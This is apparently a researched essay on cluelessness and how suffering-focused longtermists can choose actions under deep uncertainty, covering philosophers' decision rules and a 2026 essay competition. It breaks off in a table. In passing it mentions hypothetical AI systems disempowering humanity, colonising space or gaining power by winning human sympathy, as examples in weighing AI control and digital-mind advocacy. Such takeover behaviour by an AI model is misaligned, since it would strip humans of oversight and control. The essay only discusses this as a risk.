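# How to reduce suffering robustly under deep uncertainty about the long-term future

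## Why it is hard to know whether an action reduces suffering overall

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), a non-profit that studies how best to reduce severe suffering in all sentient beings, lists as an open research question how anyone can be even "somewhat confident" of changing the future for the better when the forces that will shape it are so complex. It also asks how people who work to reduce s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an exceptionally large scale in the future, can make sure that they do not increase them instead.

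Both questions arise from combining two views. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that treat preventing suffering as most important. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future should be a top moral priority because so many individuals may live in it. Someone who cares most about suffering but looks only a few years ahead can run a trial and count cases of illness. A longtermist who thinks that happy lives make the world better can try to keep humanity in existence, which is a fairly clear target. Someone who holds both views has a harder task, because a civilisation that survives may spread suffering as well as happiness. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Future Suffering & Macrostrategy*, reducing risks of astronomical suffering is likely more promising for views mainly concerned with suffering than work that mainly prevents extinction. Suffering-focused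 longtermists therefore have to change what the future is like, in a way that reduces suffering rather than increasing it.

CRS takes seriously the risk that its own favoured projects will backfire, by causing more of the harm they should prevent or a greater harm elsewhere. It asks whether this could happen with moral circle expansion, the effort to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings, and with game theory research that might prevent disastrous conflicts between advanced AI systems. It also asks how much future suffering will come from sources nobody has thought of yet, a problem philosophers call unawareness.

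### From Lenman to Greaves

The current debate goes back to James Lenman's article *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), which argues against consequentialism, the theory that the rightness of an act depends entirely on its consequences. Many acts change which people come into existence. Killing someone does, and so does holding up traffic for a few seconds, because a couple who conceive slightly later will almost certainly conceive a different child. Everything that child and its descendants do is then among the effects of the delay. Suppose that someone many centuries ago saved the life of a pregnant woman, and that Hitler was one of her descendants. The rescuer could not have foreseen that effect, and neither could anyone else at the time.

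MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) set out Lenman's argument against consequentialism. We can foresee only a tiny fraction of an act's actual consequences. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, then for most morally important acts we can hardly tell whether they are right. That would be true even of Hitler's starting the Holocaust, which vastly changed who later existed. But we can tell perfectly well that Hitler acted wrongly, so on this argument consequentialism is false.

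Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), points out that the difficulty affects more than consequentialism, since any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight. She concedes much of Lenman's case. The effects of an act do not fade with time, as some earlier philosophers had hoped, because the number of people whose identity it changes grows from one generation to the next. Greaves uses the theory of random walks to show that the sum of an act's remote effects is also very unlikely to be near zero, although others had hoped that the good and bad effects would cancel out. If each unforeseen effect is a step of one unit up or down, with equal odds, the typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps, from about 80 units after 10,000 steps to about 800 after a million. We can therefore never be much more than 50% confident that one act will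 in fact turn out better than another.

But the average end point of that walk is exactly zero, and Greaves uses this to answer the difficulty. She judges acts by expected value, the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For any story in which helping an old lady across the road leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. If we give the two stories equal credence (degree of belief), they cancel out, and helping her has the higher expected value because of its foreseeable good. Greaves calls cases like this simple cluelessness and thinks they are harmless.

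The move depends on a principle of indifference, under which we give equal credence to possibilities that our evidence does not distinguish. Lenman rejected the principle, and its most general form leads to contradictions. If you know only that a book's cover is a single colour, the principle gives red a probability of 1/2 when the options are "red" and "not red", but 1/10 when the options are ten colours. Mason, in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), replied to Lenman that the principle has no independent defence but practical rationality as a whole cannot do without it. Greaves is more optimistic, arguing that some restricted version must be true, even if nobody has managed to formulate it, because medical statistics already relies on one. Even without a precise formulation, it seems unreasonable to be 90% sure that helping old ladies produces dictators while admitting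 to having no reason for thinking so.

Simon Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, argues that we can't expect the probabilities to be exactly equal, since a person who helps the lady is more likely to befriend her later or fall in love with her son. It is enough that we have no reason to think the unforeseeable effects of helping would be systematically much better or much worse than those of walking on. Friederich also explains why such cases seem harmless. The link between the good deed and the dictator usually depends on countless other facts, so singling out the deed as "the" cause is arbitrary. However, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a reply to Greaves, argues that her distinction fails and that the simple cases remain a problem.

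### One charity, followed in both directions

Greaves worries about complex cluelessness. We face it when we have some reason to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of another, some reason to think that they would tend to be substantially worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets. The nets' direct effect, fewer deaths among young children, is about as well measured as anything in charity. In a 2020 talk, she described how the charity evaluator GiveWell had refined its estimates. In 2012, GiveWell counted little besides the deaths of children under five. By 2020 it also counted non-fatal illness, stillbirths and savings on treatment, and it accounted for insecticide resistance in mosquitoes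 and reduced immunity to malaria, which lower the estimated benefit. Greaves applauds these refinements but says they reduce our ignorance only slightly.

Saving children's lives could make the next generation larger or smaller. Children who survive will probably grow up and have children of their own, but parents tend to have fewer children where fewer die. Even if we knew that the population would grow, we would still have to know whether that is good. Growth may speed up the economy or hold it back, favour cooperation or conflict, and raise or lower the risk of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. For someone concerned above all with suffering, it also matters that a larger population means more people who can suffer and, if present habits continue, more animals on farms, though it may also mean more people and wealth for preventing suffering later.

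Some effects have nothing to do with the saved child. When foreign donors pay for health services, local people may put less pressure on their own governments to provide them, which may leave the health system worse decades later.

These effects are too large to ignore. A bednet that saves a child adds perhaps 60 years of life. Greaves argues that if humanity lasts for thousands more generations, even a modest expected change in population size will outweigh those 60 years, and she does not know whether the change is for better or worse. The principle of indifference does not settle the question. The arguments that the world has too many people and the arguments that it has too few lack the symmetry of the two stories about the old lady, so nothing requires us to give both sides equal weight.

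Greaves is not sure how much should follow from this. The choice of a degree course has the same structure, as does the decision to have children or to give up caffeine, and most people get through these without paralysis. That is some comfort to a donor, though not a great deal. A student finds out within a year or two whether the course was a mistake, and a donor will never find out what a bednet did to the 30th century. (Greaves's own tentative advice, which Friederich disputes, is to favour work aimed at the far future from the start.)

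### A numerical case

Suppose a donation prevents 14 units of suffering in total if its indirect effects go well and adds 6 if they go badly. Doing nothing has a value of 0. If the good outcome has a probability of 80%, the expected value of donating is 0.8 × 14 − 0.2 × 6 = 10. If the probability is 20%, the expected value is 0.2 × 14 − 0.8 × 6 = −2. Donating and doing nothing have the same expected value at 30%.

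On the orthodox Bayesian view, a rational person settles on one probability and acts on it. If they give the good outcome a 50% probability, the expected value is 4 and they donate. Greaves explores an alternative for cases where the evidence does not favour any one probability. A person may have imprecise credences, which are degrees of belief represented by a set of probability functions (the person's representor) instead of a single one. In this example, the representor contains at least the function that gives the good outcome 80% and the function that gives it 20%.

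The two functions rank the options differently, so the person now needs a new rule for choosing. The most widely discussed is maximality, which Greaves calls the "liberal criterion". Under this rule, an option is permissible unless some other option has higher expected value on every function in the representor.

| Option | Expected value at 80% | Expected value at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Donate | 10 | −2 |
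| Donate, with 1 extra unit of benefit | 11 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Donating does better than doing nothing on the 80% function but worse on the 20% function. Since neither option is better on both, maximality permits either.

If the donation were improved so that it was certain to prevent one more unit of suffering, its scores would rise to 11 and −1, and maximality would still permit either giving or not giving. Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening. It shows that the original options were not tied, because a small improvement to one option breaks a tie. Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally good bales of hay, would have a reason to choose if either bale had one more wisp. The improved donation does beat the original one on both functions, so a donor who can make the improved donation may no longer make the original.

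More than 2 extra units would make donating obligatory in this example. With real bednets, the worst admissible figure is far below −2, on the scale of thousands of generations. Saving a child's life, which is the reason for giving, may therefore be only a mild sweetening, too small to make donating obligatory.

Other rules give stranger results. One permits an option only if no alternative does better on any credence function, so it forbids both donating and doing nothing. Greaves leans towards the view that it is indeterminate whether either option is permissible. She thinks this comes closest to capturing the discomfort people feel in such cases. Maximality permits both options, which makes that discomfort look as trivial as that of Buridan's ass.

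Gregory Lewis, in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, thinks it is a mistake to represent uncertainty with a set of probability functions. Under maximality, one action counts as better than another only if it has higher expected value on every function in the set, so a single function can block the comparison, however implausible it is compared with the others. Even if several studies and a systematic review all found that bednets increase population growth, a function that responds weakly enough to evidence could still put the probability of this below one half. Lewis would rather make a best guess, admit that it is fragile, and put more work into the questions that matter most.

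He supports this with his record as a forecaster. In December 2017, knowing almost nothing about the politics of 27 countries, he gave a 10% chance that another EU member would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone before 2019, and none did. His error score averaged about 0.23 across all his forecasts, compared with about 0.32 for the median forecaster on the same questions. Always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions would score 0.5. This is good evidence that rough guesses beat a refusal to guess about events within a year or so, but much weaker evidence about the next thousand years. Lewis grants that nobody can check guesses about the very long run, but argues that they differ from political forecasts only in degree. Andreas Mogensen, whose *Maximal Cluelessness* takes the case for imprecise credences further than Greaves does, thinks that a single precise figure badly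 understates how uncertain we are.

People who want to reduce suffering can respond to this uncertainty in three main ways. They can conclude that total consequences give us no reason to prefer any action to any other. They can argue that some broad strategies still have better support than their alternatives. Or they can hold that we should act on the consequences we can assess and set the others aside.

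## The argument that total consequences never justify a choice

Mogensen's *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) opens by comparing two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child. For less than half that amount, on GiveWell's 2018 estimates, the Against Malaria Foundation could do as much good as preventing the death of a child under five. Effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, usually think the second charity is clearly the better choice. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that saving a life is better than making a wish come true.

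Mogensen thinks Singer should have added "all else being equal". Both gifts have effects that last for thousands of years, and on any reasonable probability function these effects account for nearly all of the difference in expected value between the gifts. Even tiny probabilities matter on that scale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that lowering the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. He assumed that adding happy lives makes the world better. Someone who prioritizes reducing suffering would calculate differently but face similarly large stakes whenever a gift made a future full of suffering slightly more or less likely.

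Nobody knows whether bednets raise or lower such risks. Mogensen argues that a rational donor's credences should therefore be spread widely enough that at least one function in the representor favours Make-A-Wish. Under maximality, which permits an option unless another beats it on every function, the donor need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation to Make-A-Wish, or the reverse. Mogensen admits he cannot prove that credences must be spread this widely. He relies on an intuition that he thinks is strong and common enough to put the burden of proof on those who deny it. He expects the same result for GiveWell's other top charities, and he doubts that projects aimed directly at the far future avoid this result, since nobody can observe whether they achieve their ultimate aims.

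The argument depends heavily on its decision rule, maximality, which Mogensen grants has faults. Suppose you know that someone will offer you two bets in a row on a proposition about which your credences are widely spread. The first pays $15 if the proposition is false and costs you $10 if it is true. The second reverses these payoffs. Taking both guarantees you $5, yet maximality lets you decline each in turn.

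Maximality can also permit an option that is not best on any function in the representor. A stricter rule permits only options that are best on at least one function. (Mogensen calls this the "liberal rule", but Greaves's "liberal criterion" is maximality.) The stricter rule forbids a common kind of caution that maximality allows. Suppose an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference requires black to be less likely than red and the second requires it to be more likely, so no single probability function supports both.

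With more than two charities to choose from, the stricter rule might exclude Make-A-Wish. If bednets do badly on some function because they lead to harmful population growth, family planning should do better than Make-A-Wish on that function. Mogensen replies that there may be no family planning project whose benefits are well enough established, and whose side effects are well enough understood, to rule out Make-A-Wish in this way.

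Mogensen claims only that we cannot rule out maximality. He is inclined to believe that the usual effective altruist priorities are right, but he cannot find a decision theory that supports them, takes the long term seriously and does not understate how little we know.

### The unawareness argument

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, drew a stronger conclusion in a 2025 sequence of essays and restated it in June 2026 in *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments*. He starts from unawareness, meaning that some possible outcomes have never occurred to us and we understand the others only very coarsely. We therefore cannot list the possibilities that an ordinary expected value calculation would need. His argument is about preferences based on an impartial comparison of total consequences for everyone affected, everywhere and at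 all times.

The argument's normative premise is that total consequences justify you in preferring action A to action B only if you can, in some sense, expect an idealised version of yourself to give A the higher expected value. This idealised self can add up all the possible consequences. You don't have to calculate anything, but following a sensible rule of thumb is not enough unless you have reason to think the rule matches what the idealised self would conclude.

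The conceptual premise is that the two actions are incomparable when our understanding of them is too coarse, because we have no argument for expecting the idealised self to put A above B, below B or level with B. To defend this premise, DiGiovanni rejects precise expected values, because we have no reason to pick one number over many others. He also rejects always making a best guess about which action is better, even without numbers.

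The empirical premise is that our understanding of any two actions is that coarse. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, gives the example of campaigning for the welfare of digital minds, AI systems that may be able to suffer. The campaign might prevent atrocities against them, but it might also help hostile AI systems take power by winning them human sympathy. Someone who learns of that danger should perhaps become more pessimistic about the possibilities nobody has thought of, but it is very unclear by how much. The answer depends on how we come to think of some possibilities and not others, and that process is biased. People who like to act may think more readily of reasons to intervene, and the possibilities anyone thinks of depend on what they happen to have read.

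Dividing the future into finer categories doesn't solve the problem. Every feature we add multiplies the number of categories, and each category remains vague. Even if we know that it is hard to tell which AI systems are sentient and that most people want to keep AI under tight control, we still cannot say whether the campaign's benefits outweigh its risks.

DiGiovanni therefore gives each action a range of expected values, one for each admissible way of filling in the details, and counts one action as better than another only if its expected value is higher under every one of them. This extends maximality to unawareness. His worked example is AI control, research on preventing AI systems from doing harm even if they have bad aims. He supposes that it could lower the probability of AI systems disempowering humanity and then colonising space by as much as 2 percentage points, or raise it by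 as much as 1. He says he made these figures up, and thinks this helps his case because we have no reason to narrow the ranges. But invented ranges cannot show that the real ones include both good and bad results, though they do put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the evidence supports something narrower.

If all three premises are true, we are never justified in preferring one action to another because of its total consequences.

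The argument still allows other reasons for acting, and DiGiovanni mentions rules such as avoiding dishonesty and virtues such as compassion. When a reader asked him whether impartial welfare really gives no basis for choosing between torturing one's family and donating $100 to help farmed shrimp, he accepted the implication but added that the torture would still violate his conscience and other moral views. In *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness*, he says he has no fleshed-out theory of altruism that does without total consequences, though he finds it intuitive that refraining from something plainly evil requires much less justification than actively trying to do good. That intuition supports ordinary decency, but compassion alone gives little guidance on which of two far-future projects to fund.

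### Why eating a sandwich is different

Nobody has thought of everything that might follow from eating a sandwich, but DiGiovanni does not conclude that we are clueless about whether it is safe to eat. We understand the relevant mechanisms well enough to predict that the sandwich won't kill us, and we have a long record of eating safely. When we deal with familiar systems on a small scale, surprises tend to be minor variations on what we expected.

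We have neither advantage when we try to improve the world as a whole. The outcome may depend on superintelligent machines, civilisations spread across space or even other universes, none of which anyone has observed. People have also repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their verdicts. For example, telling people how intelligent farmed animals are seems a good way to reduce suffering on farms, but it probably increases suffering if they respond by replacing the cleverer animals in their diet with a larger number of smaller ones. DiGiovanni infers from cases like this that more reversals are likely.

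Michael Dickens objected that the argument would also apply to everyday choices. He made the objection in *Reasons to act on your best guess*, which he entered in a competition that the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, held on the argument in August 2026. He points out that unawareness, by definition, concerns what lies outside our models, so we can't put a limit on it even when deciding whether to eat a sandwich. He has never eaten this particular sandwich before, so he has to assume that past sandwiches are a guide. If that assumption is acceptable, he sees no principle that forbids a larger one about the far future.

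DiGiovanni replies that the difference is one of degree, but with a principled threshold. Two actions become incomparable when which one is better depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. The sandwich is safe to eat under every reasonable way of filling them in, whereas different reasonable ways of filling in the far future give opposite verdicts on the same project. This reply shows only that the sandwich is safe to eat. Buying it also changes, very slightly, who meets whom and when, so DiGiovanni's conclusion applies to the total consequences of the purchase as much as to those of any donation.

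Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, finds it unclear how fine our understanding must be before we can trust a best guess. He also rejects the most radical reading of the argument, which allows no exceptions. The unclear threshold makes "never" harder to defend, but it does not show that we understand long-term projects well enough to trust our best guesses about them.

### Unknown effects and best guesses

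DiGiovanni argues that we can't count unknown consequences as zero just because we don't know whether they are good or bad overall, since not knowing doesn't make the good and bad equal. DiGiovanni adds that discovering one new consequence should change what we expect of those still undiscovered, so any balance between them would be lost. A commenter called Arepo, writing under Tremlett and Aldred's *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (2026), the post that opened the contest, agreed that we should update when we learn something but replied that genuine unknowns can still count as zero until then.

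On that narrow point Arepo seems right. Someone who gives a coin of unknown bias a 50% chance of heads, and raises the figure after a run of heads, was not wrong to start at 50%. But with the far future we are past that starting point, because we already know of many considerations on both sides. They are not symmetrical, so ignorance alone doesn't show that the remainder adds up to zero.

DiGiovanni and Dickens disagree about how to respond to a small piece of evidence. DiGiovanni imagines someone who has no idea whether a pause in AI development would do more good than harm, and who knows that nearly 34,000 people have signed a letter in favour. If the person were exactly balanced between the two views, another 6,000 signatures should tip them towards a pause, but DiGiovanni thinks they should still have no idea. Dickens doesn't share this intuition. If the number of signatures grew faster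 than he expected, he would adjust his estimate.

Lewis gives a different reason for trusting estimates: rough guesses do better than chance even when past cases give little guidance. In early 2019, for example, forecasters estimating whether Mick Mulvaney would last the year as White House chief of staff could look up staff turnover. But they had no table showing whether a rumour that his job was at risk should raise the chance of his leaving from 10% to 11% or to 67%. Forecasters make such judgements all the time, and on the whole they beat chance. If guesses about total consequences are even slightly better than chance, that might be enough to guide a choice. CRS co-founder Magnus Vinding defended a similarly modest claim in a 2025 exchange with DiGiovanni, suggesting that some heuristics may be slightly better than others in expectation.

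DiGiovanni denies that we can establish even that our intuitions about total consequences are "slightly better than chance". We have no direct evidence that they track the truth, though success in near-term forecasting is weak evidence that they do. On the other side, our intuitions may reflect biases in which possibilities occur to us, and explicit models of the far future give very wide ranges. He sees no clear way to weigh these points against each other, so he thinks the claim assumes what is in dispute. Lewis's evidence would count for more if the far future resembled politics, where an overlooked fact usually shifts a forecast without reversing it.

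Lewis also argues that precise estimates lead to better decisions in practice. In a betting market, someone whose credences span a wide range may be unable to judge whether a bet at even odds is better than no bet, and so miss out on money that someone acting on a rough guess would make.

DiGiovanni replies that this begs the question, since the standard of "better decisions" already assumes precise expected values or a precise probability distribution. This reply is unconvincing for bets that pay out within a year, because anyone can count the winnings. It is much more convincing for donations, because nobody will ever count what a donation achieved across all of time. For donations, "better" therefore has to mean better in expectation, and the two sides disagree about whose expectations to use.

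Dickens adds that people often have good reasons they cannot put into words, just as mathematicians may sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it. DiGiovanni, in a later reply to several entries, said that he had never asked for formal proof. He calls a comparison arbitrary when, on balance, we have no more justification for one verdict than for another. The analogy with mathematics is also imperfect, because proofs and counterexamples test a mathematician's hunches over the course of a career, while nothing comparable ever tests hunches about total consequences.

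### Adding a third option and a coin

Elliott Thornley won the competition with *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*. He grants imprecise credences but argues that DiGiovanni's conclusion is still false.

Suppose the probability of a proposition X, as far as you can tell, may be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.99. You can save 100 lives if X is true, save 100 lives if X is false, or save 40 lives for certain. You can also toss a fair coin to choose between the two bets. (Thornley's version has 1 life instead of 40 and a slightly wider range of probabilities.)

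| Option | Expected lives saved if X has probability 0.01 | Probability 0.5 | Probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on X | 1 | 50 | 99 |
| Bet against X | 99 | 50 | 1 |
| Save 40 for certain | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Toss a coin between the bets | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Saving 40 for certain is never the best option, because at every probability at least one of the bets is worth 50 or more. But neither bet is better at every probability, since each is worth only 1 at one end of the range. So if the bets were the only alternatives, maximality would permit saving 40 for certain.

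Thornley thinks it would be wrong to take the certain option even without the coin, and that the normative premise is therefore false. This is persuasive if the certain option saves 1 life, but if it saves 40, a cautious person might reasonably want the guarantee. His argument from the coin doesn't need that intuition. The toss is worth 50 on every function, so your idealised self would prefer it to the certain 40 whichever function reflection led to. You are then justified in preferring the toss because of its consequences, which contradicts DiGiovanni's conclusion that total consequences never justify a choice. A defender could read the empirical premise as covering coin tosses too, but then that premise would be false in this case.

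The example has fixed payoffs, but real projects do not. To extend the argument to real choices, Thornley uses a mathematical result. Under standard assumptions about the options and the representor, if an option is not best on any function, then some lottery over the other options beats it on every function. Mogensen had faulted maximality for permitting such options, but it no longer permits them once lotteries count as options.

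Thornley's real example is donating $5 to Make-A-Wish. He says reflection could hardly lead anyone to conclude that $5 is better than both $4.99 and $5.01. He calls this the test of "flanking variants" and takes it to show that the $5 donation is never best and that some lottery beats it. He advises choosing an action that is uniquely best on at least one function, such as the function you would state if forced to give numbers. In practice, a clueless person who follows this advice ends up close to Lewis's best guess.

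A commenter found a gap in the test. If a cent makes no difference, $5 is not better than its neighbours, but it may tie with them for best, and the mathematical result does not apply to ties. For example, if the certain option saved 50 lives instead of 40, it would tie for best at a probability of one half. At any other probability, one of the bets would beat it, yet no lottery would beat it at every probability. Thornley conceded that the test does not work for ruling out actions. He proposed asking directly whether reflection could lead you to judge an action best, or joint best, of all available actions. He still thinks the answer for the $5 donation is no, but he called this a much harder test to run.

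Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, liked the argument but was not persuaded by it. He thinks that being uniquely best on one function is very thin support for an action (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). For example, staying in a job at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one function and terrible on another, which favors leaving to campaign for a pause. He would not let such support override other plausible moral views. He also doubts that we can tell in practice which actions are best on some function and which are best on none.

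Clifton also questions whether anyone has to prefer the coin toss. Once the coin lands, you hold one of the two bets, and you have no preference between either bet and the certain 40, so you would no longer have a reason to go through with the plan. Thornley answers that he uses lotteries only to rule out options and does not recommend choosing the lotteries themselves.

Thornley's coin example shows that "never" is too strong as a general claim about choice under cluelessness. The example is less helpful for choosing between two projects to reduce s-risks, because his rule permits both if each is uniquely best on some function.

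### The outcome of the competition

The competition drew 76 essays. Macroscopic Ventures, a grant-making organisation, funded the prizes, and the judges were Mogensen, Clifton (the organisation's grants director) and DiGiovanni himself. Thornley won first place and $2,500. Vinding, writing under a pseudonym, and an author called Impartial Partially shared second place and received $1,500 each. Vinding proposed replacing maximality's all-or-nothing verdicts with degrees of justification. Impartial Partially defended a form of bracketing, which means basing a choice on the consequences one is not clueless about and setting the others aside. Dickens and Buhler were among seven others on the shortlist.

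Tremlett and Aldred had also offered up to $50,000 for an exceptional entry, either a critique that gave impartial altruists good reason to reject DiGiovanni's conclusion or a constructive solution as promising as existing ones such as bracketing. The judges saw some promise in the winning essays but awarded none of this money, because the entries had not significantly changed their minds. This verdict is only modest evidence that DiGiovanni's argument is sound, since he was judging criticism of his own argument and Mogensen had published a related one. The prize remains open until further notice.

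## The case that some strategies are still better than others

People can often pick a good strategy without being able to predict the outcome. Magnus Vinding's 2022 essay *Radical uncertainty about outcomes need not imply (similarly) radical uncertainty about strategies* gives the example of chess. A game can unfold in a vast number of ways, yet losing pieces without good reason is nearly always a mistake, and experienced players know many subtler rules that help in most positions. Politicians plan campaigns whose course they cannot foresee, and engineers complete large projects despite problems nobody expected.

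These examples all have narrow aims, and reducing the suffering of all sentient beings is a far broader one. Vinding accepts that broader aims make us less certain about strategies, but he expects us to remain even less certain about outcomes, as we are in many smaller projects. Some strategies also seem to work at any scale. For example, however large the world of a video game becomes, players should still gather resources, learn more and strengthen their position.

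He suggests three strategies for reducing suffering. The first is capacity building, which means building up the people, knowledge and resources available to reduce suffering later. The others are promoting concern for suffering and promoting cooperation, so that societies become more able and willing to reach compromises that steer them away from bad outcomes.

The analogy leaves out that chess players learned their rules of thumb by seeing many games through to the end, whereas nobody has seen how a single long-term future turned out. Tobias Baumann, who founded CRS with Vinding, conceded in a 2023 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Tobias Baumann on Artificial Sentience and Reducing the Risk of Astronomical Suffering*, that this lack of feedback is a major problem, and he doubted that near-term work would solve it. Someone who campaigns for an animal welfare law finds out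 whether it passes, but learns little about how to reduce suffering over the long run.

Baumann still thinks it goes too far to call every long-term effect a coin toss. Enlightenment philosophers who wrote about democracy and the rule of law had good reason to expect that spreading these ideas would help, and he thinks they were right. This is some evidence that people can improve the next few centuries. It is weaker evidence for anyone who counts animal suffering, because the centuries since the Enlightenment also brought factory farming. It also hardly bears on the next million years.

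### Baumann's priorities

Baumann (2021) had already listed priorities in more detail in *How can we reduce s-risks?* He thinks the values of future decision-makers are arguably the most fundamental influence on the future, so he recommends moral circle expansion. He would combine it with promoting suffering-focused ethics, partly to counter the possible downsides of a wider moral circle.

His political proposals include reducing polarisation, keeping people with sadistic or psychopathic traits out of power, and agreeing on rules for the use of space before anyone can settle it on a large scale. He also wants laws against extortion that would hold up in radically different circumstances, because threats between powerful agents are among the most likely routes to the worst outcomes. One idea is to give AI systems a "surrogate goal", something their designers did not originally care about,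 in the hope that anyone making threats will target that instead. But he calls all of these best guesses, and says that capacity building may be the most important thing.

Baumann's book *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) also recommends moral advocacy and better politics. According to Mat Rozas's *Review of the book* (2023), the book suggests replacing presidential systems with parliamentary ones, which might make conflict and instability less likely. It treats halting technological progress as unrealistic and favours work on making new technologies safe.

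Baumann excludes projects likely to backfire by causing great controversy, such as trying to stop technological progress altogether. A backlash could be permanent and make later advocacy harder. Severe conflict involving altruistic movements is also a possible source of s-risks, so a movement that makes enemies may increase the risk it wants to reduce. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he called a backlash perhaps the largest backfire risk and said he did not want these ideas to become part of the culture war.

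For similar reasons, he looks for common ground with other value systems. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that nearly all moral views can agree that reducing s-risks is valuable, all else being equal. Preventing extinction is more divisive. A project that many people support meets less resistance and is more likely to outlast its founders. However, people with very different values can share a mistaken belief about what a project will do.

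Baumann argues in the interview that the number of future beings outweighs the difficulty of helping them, since they may outnumber the beings alive today by a factor of a million or a billion. This argument works only if we have reason to think our efforts will do more good than harm. Otherwise, the larger number multiplies the possible harm as much as the possible benefit.

### Two ways for a strategy to fail

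DiGiovanni, in *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* (2025), describes a method, which he credits to Anni Leskelä, for checking strategies like these. He calls an intervention robust to the extent that the argument that it is net positive does not depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate. An intervention is outcome-robust if moving the variable it targets in the intended direction would be good overall. It is implementation-robust if it would move that variable in the intended direction without changing other things in ways that might outweigh the benefit.

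For example, preventing AI systems with harmful aims from colonising space may not be outcome-robust, because it is unclear whether human colonisation would be better. AI safety work may not be implementation-robust. It could make AI companies complacent and so increase the risk that AI systems disempower humanity, or it could raise the risk of extinction from another cause, such as a great-power war.

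Moral advocacy aims to widen the range of beings that people care about. It would fail the outcome test if wider concern itself led to more suffering. People who came to value wild animals might want to fill other planets with them, which would spread hunger, disease and predation. Concern for artificial minds could also help extortionists, since a threat to torture such a mind works only on someone who cares about it. Advocacy would fail the implementation test if a campaign for AI welfare became a partisan issue and turned indifferent people into committed opponents.

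Rozas thinks the ways moral circle expansion could backfire are much less plausible than the ways it could do great good. He may be right, but even an unlikely harm can outweigh a likely benefit if the harm is large enough.

Promoting cooperation looks safer, because conflict is one of the main ways the worst outcomes might come about. But the parties to an agreement look after their own interests. Two great powers that stopped competing could settle space together and take factory farming with them, which would increase suffering. Promoting cooperation could also fail the implementation test. Research into why threats succeed, published to help people resist them, would be equally useful to people who want to make them.

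These are only possibilities, and supporters of either strategy can reasonably think the benefits are more likely. But that judgement depends on details of the far future that are unusually hard to estimate, so neither strategy is robust in DiGiovanni's sense.

### An obvious strategy that may increase suffering

Vinding (2021), in *Antinatalism and reducing suffering*, argues that persuading people not to have children could increase suffering, even though every child will suffer and cause some suffering to others. The philosopher David Benatar, who defends antinatalism (the view that people should not have children), counts the suffering of animals whose habitats humans destroy, but Vinding objects that he leaves out the animals who will never be born because their habitat is gone. If wild animals' lives contain as much suffering as Vinding believes, an additional human may prevent more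 suffering than he or she causes.

Antinatalist advocacy might therefore fail the outcome test even if it reduced births. According to the website Reducing Suffering, human extinction would end human suffering but probably increase the total violence and starvation that wild animals endure.

Vinding does not offer this as a complete analysis. He thinks that antinatalists may well do good in the long run by drawing attention to suffering, but he doubts that persuading people not to have children is among the best ways to reduce it. He borrows Gregory Lewis's idea of "suspicious convergence". Lewis imagines a man who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When his listener says that she cares more about human welfare, he replies that it is the best way to promote that too. There are so many ways to influence the future that it would be a similar coincidence if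 antinatalist advocacy were the best way to reduce suffering. Vinding suggests that antinatalists instead apply their view to wild animals, where he thinks the case is stronger and more important.

The coincidence argument gives reason to doubt that antinatalist advocacy is the best strategy, but it cannot show that any alternative is good overall. The habitat argument also gives some support to DiGiovanni, who expects further discoveries to keep reversing our conclusions. Counting one more group of animals changed the apparent effect of a human birth from bad to good, and counting another group might change it back.

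### Degrees of justification

In his entry for the August 2026 competition, Vinding accepts that we are deeply unaware of what may happen, but denies that we therefore have no impartial reason to favour one strategy over another. That conclusion relies on maximality, a decision rule under which one option counts as better than another only if it is better under every function in the representor. Vinding allows that this may be a good test of whether an option is fully better, but he objects to treating it as the only test.

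Suppose that a group of beings will be tortured for life if you do nothing. The expected effect of acting ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Under maximality, you may do nothing, but if a little new evidence moved the bottom of the range just above zero, you would be obligated to act. Vinding finds it implausible that such a small update could turn the strong case for acting from irrelevant to decisive.

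He sees the same problem in ordinary choices. Taking a safety precaution may be clearly better than not taking it over one year, but the two options may be incomparable over ten thousand years. Somewhere in between, a slightly longer time horizon must change the verdict from "better" to "incomparable". Clifton suggested in reply that "better" may be a vague term, in which case there is no exact point at which the verdict changes. He admitted that people would still have to draw an arbitrary line when making decisions.

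Vinding proposes that one option can be more justified than another to some degree. He illustrates this with an index. Where neither option is better on every function, the degree to which A is favoured over B is:

(midpoint of A's range − midpoint of B's range) ÷ (half-width of A's range + half-width of B's range)

Each range runs from an option's lowest expected value in the representor to its highest, and the half-width is half the distance between them. If A is better on every function, Vinding sets the degree at 1. Negative figures favour B. For the earlier donation, which is worth between −2 and 10, the index gives the following results against doing nothing, which is worth exactly 0:

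| Option | Range | Midpoint | Half-width | Degree favoured | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
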